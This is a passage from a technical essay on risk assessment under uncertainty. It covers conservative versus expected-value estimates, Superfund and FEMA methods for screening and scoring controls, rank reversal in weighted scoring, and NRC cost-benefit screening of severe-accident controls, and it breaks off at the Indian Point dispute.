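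Critics of cautious estimates sometimes exaggerated how much caution builds up when several cautious values are multiplied. If each of five lognormal factors of equal spread has a 5 per cent chance of being too low, the chance that their product is too low is about 1 in 8,500. That is small, but nearly 400 times greater than the critics' figure of 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. As Finkel explains, the critics' figure counts only the cases where all five factors are too low. The product can also be too low when one factor is much higher than the assessor assumed and the others are slightly lower.

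The calculation also assumes that the factors are independent. They may not be. For example, an assessor who overlooks a route by which a chemical reaches people may underestimate both the concentration they receive and the number of people it reaches. When factors rise and fall together, high values coincide more often, which raises the true 95th percentile. If the three factors moved in perfect step, it would be 139.

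### The perils of prudence

Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that some cautious estimates are far more cautious than others, so ranking risks by them can put the risks in the wrong order. This is more serious than the estimates being too high, because if every estimate were ten times too high, regulators could still tell which risks were largest.

Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. If B's true risk is 1 unit, the estimates are 4 for A and 10 for B. Regulators will restrict B, and if the two are rival pesticides, farmers will switch to A, the more dangerous one. Uniform rules don't prevent this uneven overstatement. For example, when assessors always use the most sensitive species tested, estimates tend to be higher for chemicals tested on more species.

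The main case is EPA's decision in 1985 to tighten the limit on lead in petrol. Critics said the change would increase benzene, which causes cancer. EPA estimated benzene's effects by extrapolating from workers who had breathed very high concentrations down to levels more than 1,000 times lower. It was much less cautious about lead. It counted heart disease only among white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data came from them, and left out possible harm to children at lead levels below an official threshold.

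The two methods were clearly unequal, but the difference didn't lead EPA to the wrong decision. Even the inflated estimate for benzene from petrol stations was fewer than four cancers a year, whereas the lead rule might prevent 5,000 deaths. Later analysis also suggested that the rule would probably reduce benzene. The case shows that a serious distortion was possible, but it is poor evidence of how often such distortions change decisions.

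Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use the *expected value*, which is the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose one chemical carries a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, and another has a 95 per cent chance of being harmless and a 5 per cent chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. A regulator who looks at upper bounds will prefer the first, but the expected risk from the second is 1 in 20,000, which is half as large.

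Their argument appears to conflict with current EPA guidance, which describes first-tier results as suitable for setting priorities and comparing sites. The two can be reconciled if "priorities" means deciding which hazards to study next, since a hazard that assessors have overstated will probably move down the list once they study it. But a regulator who uses first-tier estimates to decide which of two pesticides to ban could easily ban the safer one.

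### Finkel's reply

Finkel agreed that using the same assumption everywhere produces uneven caution, so regulators may unknowingly compare an estimate that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low with one that has a 1 in 10 chance. But he argued that the estimates were not systematically too high, because many standard assumptions were not cautious.

Assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose can underestimate the risk at low doses, though many people thought it was the most cautious plausible choice. For vinyl chloride, extrapolating from animals given high doses produced a potency nine times lower than extrapolating from animals given low doses. The body converts vinyl chloride into a more dangerous substance, and at high doses the enzymes that do this can't keep up, so extra vinyl chloride has less effect. Assuming that everyone is equally sensitive can also underestimate the risk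 to some people. Finkel's tentative analysis suggested that 5 per cent of people might be about 25 times as susceptible to cancer as the average person.

The best general evidence Finkel cites is a comparison by Allen, Crump and Shipp of 23 substances with data from both animals and people. On average, the animal tests predicted the human risk about right, with large errors in both directions. Finkel admits that critics could call this comparison unfair because it leaves out chemicals that cause cancer in rodents but have never been shown to do so in people.

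Finkel's second argument was about the consequences of being wrong. Choosing the 95th percentile is like judging that an underestimate is 19 times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, while choosing the median treats them as equally bad. Neither judgement is scientific, and asking only for the "best estimate" still involves making one. A best estimate can also change greatly with a small change in the data. Finkel discusses two otherwise identical animal tests whose results differed by a single tumour. The best estimates of the risk differed by a factor of 174, but the upper limits by only 25 per cent.

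Expected values can also be higher than cautious estimates, contrary to what Nichols and Zeckhauser said. In the example with three factors, the mean of the product is about 4.5, well below the 95th percentile of 17. But if each factor is uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, as Finkel supposes, the 95th percentile of the product is about 700 times the median and the mean is about 2,800 times, because a few enormous values pull the mean up. A regulator who switched from the 95th percentile to the expected value would then have to raise the estimate fourfold.

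Nichols and Zeckhauser also disagree with Finkel about whether to average rival theories. Suppose one theory puts a chemical's risk at 2 in 100,000 and an equally plausible one puts it at zero. Nichols and Zeckhauser would use 1 in 100,000. Finkel objects that this figure is wrong under either theory, that the weights are subjective, and that people may want to know whether they face a certain small risk or an even chance of a larger one. The average seems reasonable for a regulator who handles hundreds of chemicals, since the errors will partly cancel out. For a single decision that is hard to reverse, the average hides the most useful fact, that more research could show the risk to be zero.

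Finkel (1996), in *Who's Exaggerating?*, was still responding to claims in Congress that risk experts were too cautious, and the Mercatus Center (2012) later argued that policy choices built into risk assessments distort estimates of what regulations achieve. Finkel's examples are good evidence against the claim that official estimates are always inflated. They don't resolve the complaint about priorities and probably strengthen it, because if some estimates are too high and others are too low, ranking hazards by those estimates is even less reliable than Nichols and Zeckhauser thought.

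### From worst case to probability distributions

*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels of sophistication in dealing with uncertainty, numbered 0 to 5. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the workshop, with invented figures.

| Level | What analysts produce | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identification of the hazard | "Solvent can evaporate into the air." |
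| 1 | Worst case | "If every drum leaked with the doors shut, the level would be 500." |
| 2 | Plausible upper bound | "On a bad day it could be 50." |
| 3 | Best estimate | "It is probably about 5." |
| 4 | A probability distribution | "It will be above 10 on about one day in five." |
| 5 | Several distributions, to show doubt about the probabilities themselves | "It will be above 10 on between 5 and 50 per cent of days, depending on how fast the solvent evaporates." |

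Level 5 separates variability from lack of knowledge. The solvent level changes from day to day no matter what the owner learns, but testing how fast the solvent evaporates would narrow the range of 5 to 50 per cent. Level 4 combines both in one number, so she can't tell whether a test would help.

Higher levels take more work and are not always worth it. Level 0 is enough if the owner can cheaply switch to a solvent that doesn't evaporate, and level 2 is enough if the upper bound is below the safe limit. Level 3 can be less useful than level 2 because a best estimate on its own does not show how large the hazard could be.

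Even a full set of distributions may suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Aven and Zio (2011) note that purely probabilistic treatments of uncertainty are open to challenge and discuss alternatives such as imprecise probabilities, which use ranges instead of single values. Decision-makers also may not see the distributions. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) found that EPA's uncertainty analyses often appeared in appendices, and that the summaries did not always give the range of possible outcomes.

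### When to relax caution

A refined estimate needs its own range of uncertainty. In 1987, EPA lowered its estimate of the potency of methylene chloride, an industrial solvent, by a factor of 8.8. The new figure came from industry researchers' model of how the bodies of mice and people process the chemical. The model required 46 biological measurements, such as the flow of blood through different organs, and EPA used a single best estimate for each. Two government scientists then ran the model 1,000 times with plausible ranges for all 46. More than 5 per cent of the results were higher than EPA's original estimate, according to Finkel. The model may have been an improvement, but it didn't justify treating the lower figure as established.

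Refinement should also improve the estimate as a whole. At a smelter in Tacoma, better data reduced the estimate of arsenic from the main chimneys to about a quarter of the earlier figure. The same work showed that leaks from valves and other equipment were about twice as large as people had thought. Because the leaks were closer to the ground, where people breathe, the two corrections roughly balanced. If EPA had corrected only the chimney figure, the total estimate would have become less accurate.

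This can happen whenever excess caution in one place makes up for an omission in another. Finkel therefore wanted anyone proposing a refinement to show that it doesn't make the overall estimate worse. That seems fair where analysts know they have left something out. But if this requirement were applied too strictly, it would protect bad assumptions indefinitely, because nobody can prove that an estimate has no undiscovered omissions.

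New evidence also has to be about the hazard being estimated. The ground test of the Ares I motor provided such evidence for the force inside the motor, but the Ares I-X flight used a different motor. A lower estimate also needs a better reason than compromise. EPA at first justified a proposed 17-fold cut in its estimate for dioxin, a toxic pollutant, partly by saying that the new figure was near the middle of a range between two conflicting models.

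Most conservative estimates should fall when better information arrives, but some should rise. If analysts set 100 estimates at the true 95th percentile, about five of the hazards will be larger than estimated. With 60 independent hazards, the chance that none is larger than estimated is less than 5 per cent. An organisation that has refined 60 such estimates and lowered every one either was more cautious at the start than it claimed or is refining them selectively.

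Estimates can be refined selectively even when everyone involved is honest. Finkel notes that agencies have little money to re-examine chemicals they have already assessed, so they rely for new data mainly on companies and industry groups, which are likely to pay for studies they expect to lower the estimate. Tiered assessment has a similar effect, because assessors refine only the estimates that came out above the safe level. They may also stop measuring as soon as the figure falls below that level, even though another measurement might have pushed it back up.

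When researchers don't choose their cases this way, new data can raise the risk estimate, lower it or barely change it. Finkel describes a study of three chemicals in which scientists measured DNA damage instead of only counting tumours. The new data barely changed the relationship between dose and effect for one chemical, but suggested that the risk at small doses was lower for another and higher for the third.

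It is also suspicious when the estimate for a single hazard falls many times in a row. The first reduction may just remove deliberate caution. After that, if the estimate is a fair average of the possibilities, the next revision should on average leave it unchanged. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of five falls in a row would be 1 in 32.

A fair estimate of the risk of a rare disaster will drop slightly after every year without an accident and jump when one happens, so downward revisions are more likely than upward ones. Honest analysts should therefore expect a long run of small reductions, which is only weak evidence that the hazard is small.

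## Screening a long list of controls against several criteria

A common method is to list possible controls by type of action, remove any that fail a fixed requirement, then remove any that another control beats on every criterion, and score the rest.

US regulators have long used a version of this in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up sites contaminated with hazardous waste. *Remedial investigation/feasibility study and selection of remedy*, a regulation available on eCFR, sets out the criteria, and EPA described the procedure in detailed guidance in October 1988.

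### Listing options by type of action

Teams that follow EPA's guidance first list the general kinds of action for each contaminated medium, such as soil, groundwater or air. For solid waste, these include restricting access, containing the waste, removing it and treating it. Each kind of action covers several technologies, and each technology covers several processes. For example, capping is a containment technology, and engineers can make a cap from clay, a synthetic membrane or several layers.

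Starting with kinds of action and working down to specific controls makes it harder to overlook a whole approach, for example by listing six caps and no treatment. The team then picks one process to represent each technology, so a clay cap may represent all caps until designers settle the details. According to EPA, this loses little, because costs usually depend more on the technology than on the process chosen within it.

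Finally, the team combines technologies into plans for the whole site. The seven plans in EPA's example range from doing nothing, through a limited plan with a fence, to incinerating the soil and treating the groundwater. The regulation requires agencies to include a no-action option, which may have no chance of being adequate but gives the team a baseline for judging the others.

### Tests that an option must pass

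If the list is still too long, the agency screens it on effectiveness, cost and *implementability*, which means whether the control can be built, run and permitted at this site. The agency must drop any option that would not adequately protect health and the environment. It may also drop options that are impractical, overpriced or much less effective than others. Even a grossly excessive cost is only one of several factors the agency considers.

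The agency then compares the remaining options on nine criteria in three groups.

| Group | Criteria | How the agency uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Overall protection of health and the environment; compliance with environmental laws | An option must meet both, unless the agency waives a legal requirement |
| Primary balancing | Long-term effectiveness; reduction of toxicity, mobility or volume through treatment; short-term effectiveness; implementability; cost | The agency looks for the best balance, with emphasis on long-term effectiveness and treatment |
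| Modifying | Acceptance by the state; acceptance by the community | The agency may change its choice after hearing comments |

*Threshold criteria* are pass-or-fail tests, while the balancing criteria are *trade-off criteria*, where a good result on one can make up for a poor result on another. The early screen applies both sets more roughly and leaves out state and community acceptance. It can therefore remove an option that residents would have preferred before they see the proposed plan, although EPA encourages teams to ask residents for their views along the way.

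The thresholds are not entirely firm. For chemicals that cause cancer, agencies generally aim for a lifetime risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and start from the stricter figure. A treatment that leaves a risk of 1 in 100,000 passes or fails depending on where in that range the agency sets its goal. The agency settles its final goals only when it chooses a remedy, so it may have to drop an option for missing a provisional goal that later changes.

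Tests of feasibility are usually safer to apply early because a better estimate of the hazard is less likely to change their results. In EPA's example of polluted groundwater in fractured rock, one option is a trench to intercept the water, but workers would have to dig deep through the rock. Another is to send the water to a licensed treatment facility, but the nearest one is 250 miles away.

EPA expected teams to take no more than ten options through to detailed study. A year later, EPA's *The Feasibility Study* (1989) said that five was generally enough for controlling the source of the pollution. But EPA recognises that teams often lack the data to judge new technologies on the same basis as established ones, and wants teams to keep the new ones if there is reason to expect a significant advantage.

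### Weak controls that work together

Suppose a hazard has to fall fivefold, and the list contains two controls that each cut it threefold. Each fails the screen on its own, but if their effects multiply, using both cuts the hazard ninefold, which is more than required.

Whether effects multiply depends on how the controls work. In the workshop from earlier examples, the level of solvent vapour is roughly the rate of evaporation divided by the flow of fresh air. A lid that cuts evaporation to a third and a small fan that triples the airflow act on different parts of that fraction, so together they cut the level ninefold. Two such fans would cut it only fivefold, which only just passes, because each fan adds twice the original airflow. A second lid on top of the first might add almost nothing.

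The two controls can pass even if they are far from fully independent. To cut the level fivefold, together they may let through no more than 20 per cent. The lid alone lets through 33 per cent, so the other control has to stop only 40 per cent of what remains, although it would stop 67 per cent if used alone.

Checking combinations takes time because ten controls make 45 pairs and 1,023 sets of one or more. EPA saves work by treating parts of a site separately where they don't affect each other. For example, a team with three ways to control the source, three for the soil and four for the groundwater has 36 possible plans but only ten options to describe. Where the parts do interact, the team has to consider them together. Solvents in soil may keep leaking into the groundwater, so engineers who ignore the effect of removing the soil may plan for more pumping than they need.

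The Superfund regulation encourages agencies to combine controls. They are expected to treat the most dangerous waste where practicable, contain what remains, and add legal restrictions on the use of land or water. These restrictions can't normally be the whole remedy, but they can supplement other controls because the agency applies the protection test to the whole plan.

Keenan and Oldfield's *Overview of an Option Screening Tool* describes a spreadsheet that helps New Zealand councils screen and combine measures against floods and landslides. The user describes the place by choosing a setting for each of three factors. For floods, these are topography, development and the level of flood hazard. Each measure has a rating for its relevance to each setting, and the user hides measures with low ratings. For instance, restoring old flow channels has a higher rating for flat lowland than for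 highlands.

The user then combines the remaining measures into schemes. An example based on the Buller River has four: keep things as they are, restore old channels, remove confining embankments, or protect the banks with rock. The last three all include planning controls and monitoring, which would do little to stop a flood by themselves.

The flood hazard is one of the settings, so a user whose estimate changes can select a different setting and quickly get a new list. The ratings are generic, though, and may not suit a particular river. One of the quick filters keeps only measures that rate high on all three factors, so it drops any measure that rates moderate on one of them. Keenan and Oldfield advise users to review the rejected measures, and they warn against using the tool to rank options. Superfund's procedure takes much longer, but it relies on data from the site itself.

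### Options that another beats on every criterion

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A team can remove dominated options without agreeing on which criteria matter most, because no set of weights would rank a dominated option first.

In the groundwater example in the EPA guidance, a cap of clay and soil likely dominates a concrete cap on the measures compared here. Concrete is prone to weathering and cracking, and needs a lot of maintenance. Clay and soil can also crack, but the cracks partly reseal on their own, and the cap is cheap to build and maintain. Both caps are easy to install and restrict later use of the land.

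That conclusion holds only for the criteria on the list. If lorries have to cross the site, concrete may be better. A dominated control can also be useful in combination with others, for example if the control that dominates it would get in the way of the other equipment.

### Weighted scores

Teams often score the remaining options with a weighted sum:

V(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

Here vᵢ(a) is the score of option *a* on criterion *i*, from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1. INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describes this as the most common value model for decisions with several objectives.

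The weight given to a criterion should reflect how much the options differ on it, as well as how important it is in general. UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), uses the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the choice.

The reason follows from how the scores work. Suppose every dollar saved is worth *k* points, and the options cost between c_min and c_max. Moving from the most expensive option to the cheapest raises the cost score from 0 to 1, which adds w to the total. It also saves c_max − c_min dollars, so

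w = k(c_max − c_min)

The weight on cost is therefore proportional to the range of costs. If removing the most expensive option shrinks the range from $49,000 to $7,000, the weight on cost should fall to a seventh of its previous value, before the team rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Analysts call weights that take account of the range *swing weights*.

In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) identified 12 common mistakes in this kind of judgement. He defines a trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. People can give such a figure if asked "How much would you pay to cut the vapour from 10 per cent to 3 per cent?" but not if asked "Is safety more important than money?"

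Adding scores also assumes that the value of a result on one criterion doesn't depend on the results on the others. Morton and Fasolo warn in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA* that dependent criteria can be a serious trap. Suppose an assessor scores the vapour level and the hours people spend in the room as separate criteria. If nobody enters the room, a control that lowers the vapour level still earns points, even though it protects nobody.

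A weighted sum lets good results make up for bad ones, so a control that leaves workers in danger might rank first because it is cheap. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for UK officials, suggests setting absolute minimums and removing options that miss them before scoring. When public spending is involved, UK policy allows this kind of scoring only for long lists, and analysts must compare the shortlist by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

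### When the order of tests decides

The table shows three controls for the workshop, with invented figures.

| Control | Vapour that remains | Cost | Time to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction fan | 10% | $1,000 | 1 week |
| Solvent that evaporates less | 3% | $8,000 | 8 weeks |
| Sealed line | 0.1% | $50,000 | 12 weeks |

The owner would like a control that leaves no more than 5 per cent of the vapour, costs no more than $10,000 and is ready within a month. If she screens by vapour and then by cost, she removes first the fan and then the sealed line, which leaves the new solvent. But if she starts with time, only the fan passes, and she buys it without checking how much vapour it leaves.

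The psychologist Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, proposed that people choose by narrowing down options in this way. A reference entry, also called *Elimination by aspects*, gives the example of a traveller who rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach, and so on until one is left. In Tversky's theory, people pick each test at random but are more likely to pick the more important ones. If the owner gives vapour a weight of 45, cost 35 and time 20, she chooses the new solvent about 69 per cent of the time and the fan about 31 per cent.

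The order matters because she stops as soon as one control is left. If she applied all three tests to every control, none would pass, whatever the order. That result is less convenient but more useful, because it shows that she has to relax a requirement or look for another option.

### When an irrelevant option decides

Weighted scores avoid the problem of order, but removing a losing option can still change which one ranks first. Suppose the owner uses the same weights (0.45, 0.35 and 0.20) and scores the controls on each criterion from 0 for the worst on the list to 1 for the best. The new solvent scores highest overall and the sealed line lowest. If she removes the sealed line and rescores the other two, the fan scores highest.

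| | Fan | New solvent | Sealed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three controls | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Sealed line removed, same weights | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| Sealed line removed, weights adjusted | 0.36 | 0.64 | – |

This change in order is called *rank reversal*. While the sealed line was on the list, the $7,000 difference between the fan and the solvent was a small part of a $49,000 range. With the sealed line removed, that difference is the whole range, and the solvent's cost score falls from 0.86 to 0. In effect, each dollar now counts seven times as much as before. Adjusting the weights for the new ranges, as in the last row, puts the solvent back in first place.

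The same error could occur with the illustrative table in the UK guidance. With one set of weights, option C scores 83 and option A scores 82.5. Option B comes last and scores lower than both A and C on every criterion, so an analyst could reasonably remove it. If she then rescaled the remaining scores to run from 0 to 100 but kept the same weights, A would score 80.8 and C would score 70. Removing a dominated option is safe only if the analyst keeps the original scores or adjusts the weights to match the new ranges.

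Analysts can also prevent the problem by fixing the ends of each scale before they look at the options. The Government Analysis Function's guide calls the result a *global scale*, as opposed to a *local scale*, which runs from the worst option on the list to the best.

People who use no formula can be inconsistent in a similar way. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, reviewed evidence on how far people's choices obey several principles of consistency. One is *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that a third option shouldn't change someone's preference between the other two. They argued that many violations of these principles are related.

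### Plus-and-minus checklists

US disaster planners can use a simpler method called STAPLEE, a checklist of social, technical, administrative, political, legal, economic and environmental factors. *Using Benefit-Cost Review in Mitigation Planning* (Federal Emergency Management Agency, 2007) shows how to score actions with it. For each factor, planners give an action up to 2 points for its benefits and subtract 1 for its drawbacks. They can also double the points for factors they consider more important, which are the technical and economic ones in the agency's example.

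| Action | Deaths avoided in 20 years | Simple score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floodproof ten businesses | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Build tornado shelters for 50 homes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Broadcast an educational video | No estimate | −1 | −1 |

Floodproofing scores much higher than the shelters, although the shelters would save five times as many lives. STAPLEE has no heading for lives saved, and both actions get the maximum of 2 for technical benefits. Floodproofing gets 2 more points for economic benefits because it would prevent about $95,000 of damage a year.

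Adding a heading for lives might not help. If the shelters scored 2 under it and floodproofing scored 1, it would need a weight of more than 3 for the shelters to rank first. The *Mitigation Action Evaluation Worksheet* (2021) includes life safety, but planners can score it only −1, 0 or 1, so the shelters and floodproofing would probably both get 1.

A rough calculation with FEMA's figures favours the shelters. Over 20 years, floodproofing would prevent about $1.9 million of damage. The shelters would save four more lives but cost about $150,000 more, including the homeowners' share, so they are the better investment if preventing a death is worth more than about $500,000. That is far less than US agencies usually assume. The town should probably do both, since floodproofing pays for itself in just over a year.

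The scoring also has no thresholds, so an action that breaks the law loses only one point under the legal heading, and popularity could offset that loss. In a Superfund clean-up, the same action would be ruled out unless the agency had grounds for a waiver.

FEMA acknowledges that simple scores can produce a questionable ranking and tells planners to check the result against common sense. The U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit suggests changing or adding criteria to suit the project's goals. A checklist seems useful for reminding planners to consider permits and neighbours, but it is a poor way to decide which controls to discard.

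FEMA ranked these three actions using four methods: lists of pros and cons, high-medium-low ratings of each factor, simple scores, and weighted scores. All four gave the same order. This is only weak evidence that such methods agree, because FEMA used three invented actions and the same judgements each time. The size of the gaps between actions also varied by method. Floodproofing and the shelters were close in the high-medium-low ratings, but 3 points apart in the simple scores and 5 in the weighted scores.

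Disagreement between users may matter more than the choice of method. In the UK example, option A leads 85 to 78.5 when the second criterion has 50 per cent of the total weight. Raising that weight to 60 per cent and lowering two of the others by 5 percentage points each puts option C in front. People who agreed on every score could easily disagree by that much about the weights.

### How to remove options safely

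Suppose the highest safe level of a hazard is 1, and a control lets through a fraction *p* of the hazard. If the true level is *H*, the control is too weak when *p* × *H* is more than 1. The team doesn't know *H*, but it has a plausible range from *L* to *U*. If *p* × *L* is more than 1, the control is too weak everywhere in that range, and the team can remove it from the list without knowing *H*. If *p* × *L* is 1 or less, the control may be enough, so it should stay on the list.

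Before removing a weak control, a team should therefore test it against the lowest plausible hazard and, if *p* is also uncertain, assume the control's best plausible performance. Before approving a control, the team should assume the highest plausible hazard and, if *p* is also uncertain, the control's worst plausible performance.

Suppose the vapour level in the workshop is between 3 and 50, and the limit is 1. A loose lid that halves evaporation would leave 1.5 at best, so it fails across the whole range. The extraction fan lets through a tenth of the vapour and is enough up to a level of 10, so it stays on the list. The sealed line also stays, because the owner may need it if the level is above 10.

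The lid may still be worth keeping to use with the fan. If their effects multiply, together they let through a twentieth, which is enough for levels up to 20. At any level between 10 and 20, the lid could save her from buying a $50,000 sealed line. So the full rule is to remove a control only if, throughout the plausible range, every combination that includes it either fails a fixed requirement or is no better than one without it. Teams can't check every combination, but they can try each weak control with the most promising strong ones.

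The same reasoning applies to cost. EPA wants early cost estimates to be accurate enough that better figures won't overturn the decisions based on them. For detailed studies, it accepts estimates where the true cost may be anywhere from 30 per cent below the estimate to 50 per cent above it. If the errors are independent, one option's estimate has to be more than 1.5/0.7, or about 2.1, times another's before the team can be sure it costs more. A smaller gap may be enough when the estimates share errors, which is why EPA emphasises relative accuracy at this stage.

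This rule leaves a long list when the range is wide. If the hazard is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, few controls fail across the whole range. A team that can study only five options may have to set the others aside, but it should record them as "not studied", since "rejected" suggests somebody found a fault.

The record should also include what would bring each control back. The table gives some possible entries, based on the examples above.

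| Control | Reason for removal | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Loose lid, used alone | Leaves 1.5 even at the lowest plausible level of 3 | The lowest plausible level falls to 2 |
| Solvent that evaporates less | Takes eight weeks, and the deadline is four | The deadline moves |
| Trench for polluted groundwater | Requires deep digging through rock | A survey finds a route through softer ground |
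| Off-site treatment | The nearest facility is 250 miles away | A nearer facility opens |

NASA's design with two rings of springs for Ares I became practical for this kind of reason, when titanium made it light enough.

EPA requires teams to document why they screened options out, and planners use FEMA's *Mitigation Action Selection* worksheet to record actions they did not select, for later reference. Neither record has to include the conditions that would reverse the decision. EPA's 1988 guidance allows a team to reconsider a discarded option if similar ones continue to do well or if new information reveals an advantage, but EPA expected this to be unusual. The wording fits a discovery about the control better than a lower estimate of the hazard, which could make a dozen discarded controls adequate at once.

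When a clean-up leaves waste above the level for unrestricted use, the Superfund regulation requires the agency to review the remedy it chose at least every five years. If the agency also kept a list like the one above, it could check at the same time whether any of its reasons for discarding the other remedies had changed.

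## Cost-benefit screening of accident controls at nuclear plants

When the owner of a US nuclear plant applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to renew the plant's licence, the owner usually has to study extra controls against severe accidents, which badly damage the reactor core and may release radioactive material. These controls, which the NRC calls *severe accident mitigation alternatives*, include new equipment, better procedures and more training. The owner compares the cost of each control with the value of the harm it would prevent. The requirement goes back to 1989, when a federal court ruled against the NRC in a case about the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania.

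### From a long list to a short one

NRC's *National Environmental Policy Act Cost-Benefit Analysis Guidance* describes the procedure, which has five main steps:

1. Analysts use a risk model of the plant to find the failures that contribute most to the risk of a severe accident.
2. They list controls that would act on those failures. Ideas come from the model, from studies of similar reactors, from standard lists that the industry keeps, and sometimes from the public.
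3. They drop controls that don't suit the reactor's design or that the plant already has, merge those that overlap, and drop any with an excessive cost or a very low benefit.
4. They make a rough estimate of what each remaining control would cost. If it costs more than it would be worth to remove *all* the risk of a severe accident, they drop it.
5. For the controls that are left, they estimate how much of the risk each one would really remove, and work out its cost in more detail.

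The *maximum benefit* is the value of removing all the risk. It has four parts: radiation doses to the public, damage to property outside the plant, radiation doses to workers, and costs at the plant, such as clean-up and replacement electricity. Analysts convert each part into dollars, discount future amounts, add the four parts and subtract the cost of the control. If the result is negative, they drop the control.

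Analysts assume in step 4 that a control works perfectly, and their rough cost leaves out maintenance and the electricity the owner has to buy while workers install it. Both choices keep more controls on the list, so analysts are less likely to discard a worthwhile one. But they make no similar allowance for the size of the hazard. They take the maximum benefit from the plant's risk model, and if the model understates the risk, they may drop a control that is worth having.

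Step 4 does handle combinations well. In the workshop, a loose lid that was too weak on its own might have been enough together with a fan. But if a control costs more than the maximum benefit, adding other controls can't make it worthwhile, because the combination would cost at least as much and couldn't remove more than all of the risk.

### Fifty controls in nineteen calculations

Step 4 is an example of *bounding analysis*, which checks whether a conclusion holds under an extreme assumption. Analysts can also assume that only one part of the plant is perfect, instead of the whole plant. This lowers the maximum a control could be worth, so it screens out more controls.

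NRC's *Postulated Accidents* (2001), part of the environmental review for one plant's licence renewal, has a table of 50 controls that analysts tested with only 19 calculations. These are some of them:

| Part of the plant | Extreme assumption | Controls tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | They work perfectly for 24 hours | More capacity, fuel cells, another way to charge them, new batteries | All dropped |
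| Power from the grid | It never fails | Nine controls, including gas turbines and underground power lines | All dropped |
| Steam generator tubes | They never rupture | Seven controls, including new steam generators and inspecting every tube | All dropped |
| Circuit breakers | They never fail | A repair procedure | Dropped |
| Switching to recirculated cooling water | Operators never fail to do it | More emphasis on switching in time; an automatic switch | Emphasis kept, automatic switch dropped |

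A plant relies on batteries for some of its equipment when other power fails. The analysts assumed that any of the four controls would work without fault for a day, found that this was still not worth the price, and dropped all four at once. They therefore didn't need to work out how much longer a fuel cell would last than a battery.

Only one of the 50 controls passed the screening. After a large leak, operators have to stop pumping cooling water from a tank and start reusing the water that has collected at the bottom of the building. Putting more emphasis on doing this in time passed, but installing an automatic switch did not. Both had the same assumed benefit, so the automatic switch must have failed on cost. That fits the typical costs in NRC's guidance, which range from tens of thousands of dollars for a simple procedure change to a few million for hardware.

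A bounding analysis covers only the accidents in the model. Assuming that batteries work perfectly for 24 hours shows little about a blackout that lasts for days, and the 2011 Fukushima accident involved an extended loss of power. The model also has to give each cause of accidents roughly the right frequency. If it understates the frequency of grid power loss by a factor of ten, it will understate the value of preventing that loss by about the same factor. Under the guidance, analysts should include external events, such as earthquakes, only as far as the available methods allow.

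### When the estimate of the hazard is too low

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost $5 billion. The risk then costs an average of $100,000 a year. If *C* is the yearly cost, *r* the discount rate and *t* the number of years, removing all of the risk is worth

C × (1 − e^(−rt)) / r

Over 20 years at a 7 per cent discount rate, the maximum benefit is about 10.8 times the yearly cost, or about $1.08 million. A control that costs $2 million fails the screen, however well it works.

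Suppose accidents would cost ten times as much as the analysts thought. The maximum benefit is then $10.8 million, so the same control passes the screen and the analysts estimate how much of the risk it would remove. If it would remove 30 per cent, it is worth about $3.2 million and the owner should buy it.

| Yearly cost of the risk | Value of removing all of it | Value of removing 30 per cent | What happens to the $2 million control |
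|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1.08 million | $0.32 million | Dropped at step 4 |
| $300,000 | $3.2 million | $0.97 million | Passes step 4, fails step 5 |
| $1,000,000 | $10.8 million | $3.2 million | Passes both |

This control breaks even if the risk is about 6.2 times the first estimate. An error that large is not absurd for very rare accidents, though its likelihood depends on the plant. Applying the fivefold margin for unidentified accidents from NASA's example would raise the maximum benefit to $5.4 million and keep the control on the list, though the control itself would be worth only about $1.6 million.

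Assuming that a control is perfect also gives some protection against underestimating the hazard, but the most effective controls get the least protection. If a control would remove 30 per cent of the risk, the assumption overstates its value by a factor of 3.3, so the screen can't wrongly drop it unless the true risk is more than 3.3 times the estimate. If a control would remove 90 per cent, the screen could wrongly drop it when the true risk is only about 11 per cent above the estimate.

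The guidance recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change their assumptions and see whether the conclusions change. They might vary the discount rate, the number of years, the speed of evacuation or the dollar value of a radiation dose. In the example, a discount rate of 3 per cent would raise the maximum benefit to about $1.5 million. But the guidance describes this analysis after the screen, as part of the closer study of the remaining controls. If analysts apply it only to those controls, they can't find out whether they were wrong to drop any of the others.

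### The Indian Point dispute

A dispute over the Indian Point plant tested some of these assumptions. In April 2007 the plant's owner, Entergy, applied to run its two reactors, 24 miles from New York City, for another 20 years. New York State objected that Entergy's analysis did not accurately reflect the cost of cleaning up after a severe accident, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC calls for re-evaluation of Indian Point data* (2016). In July 2008 a licensing board, a panel of NRC administrative judges, agreed to hear the state's case.

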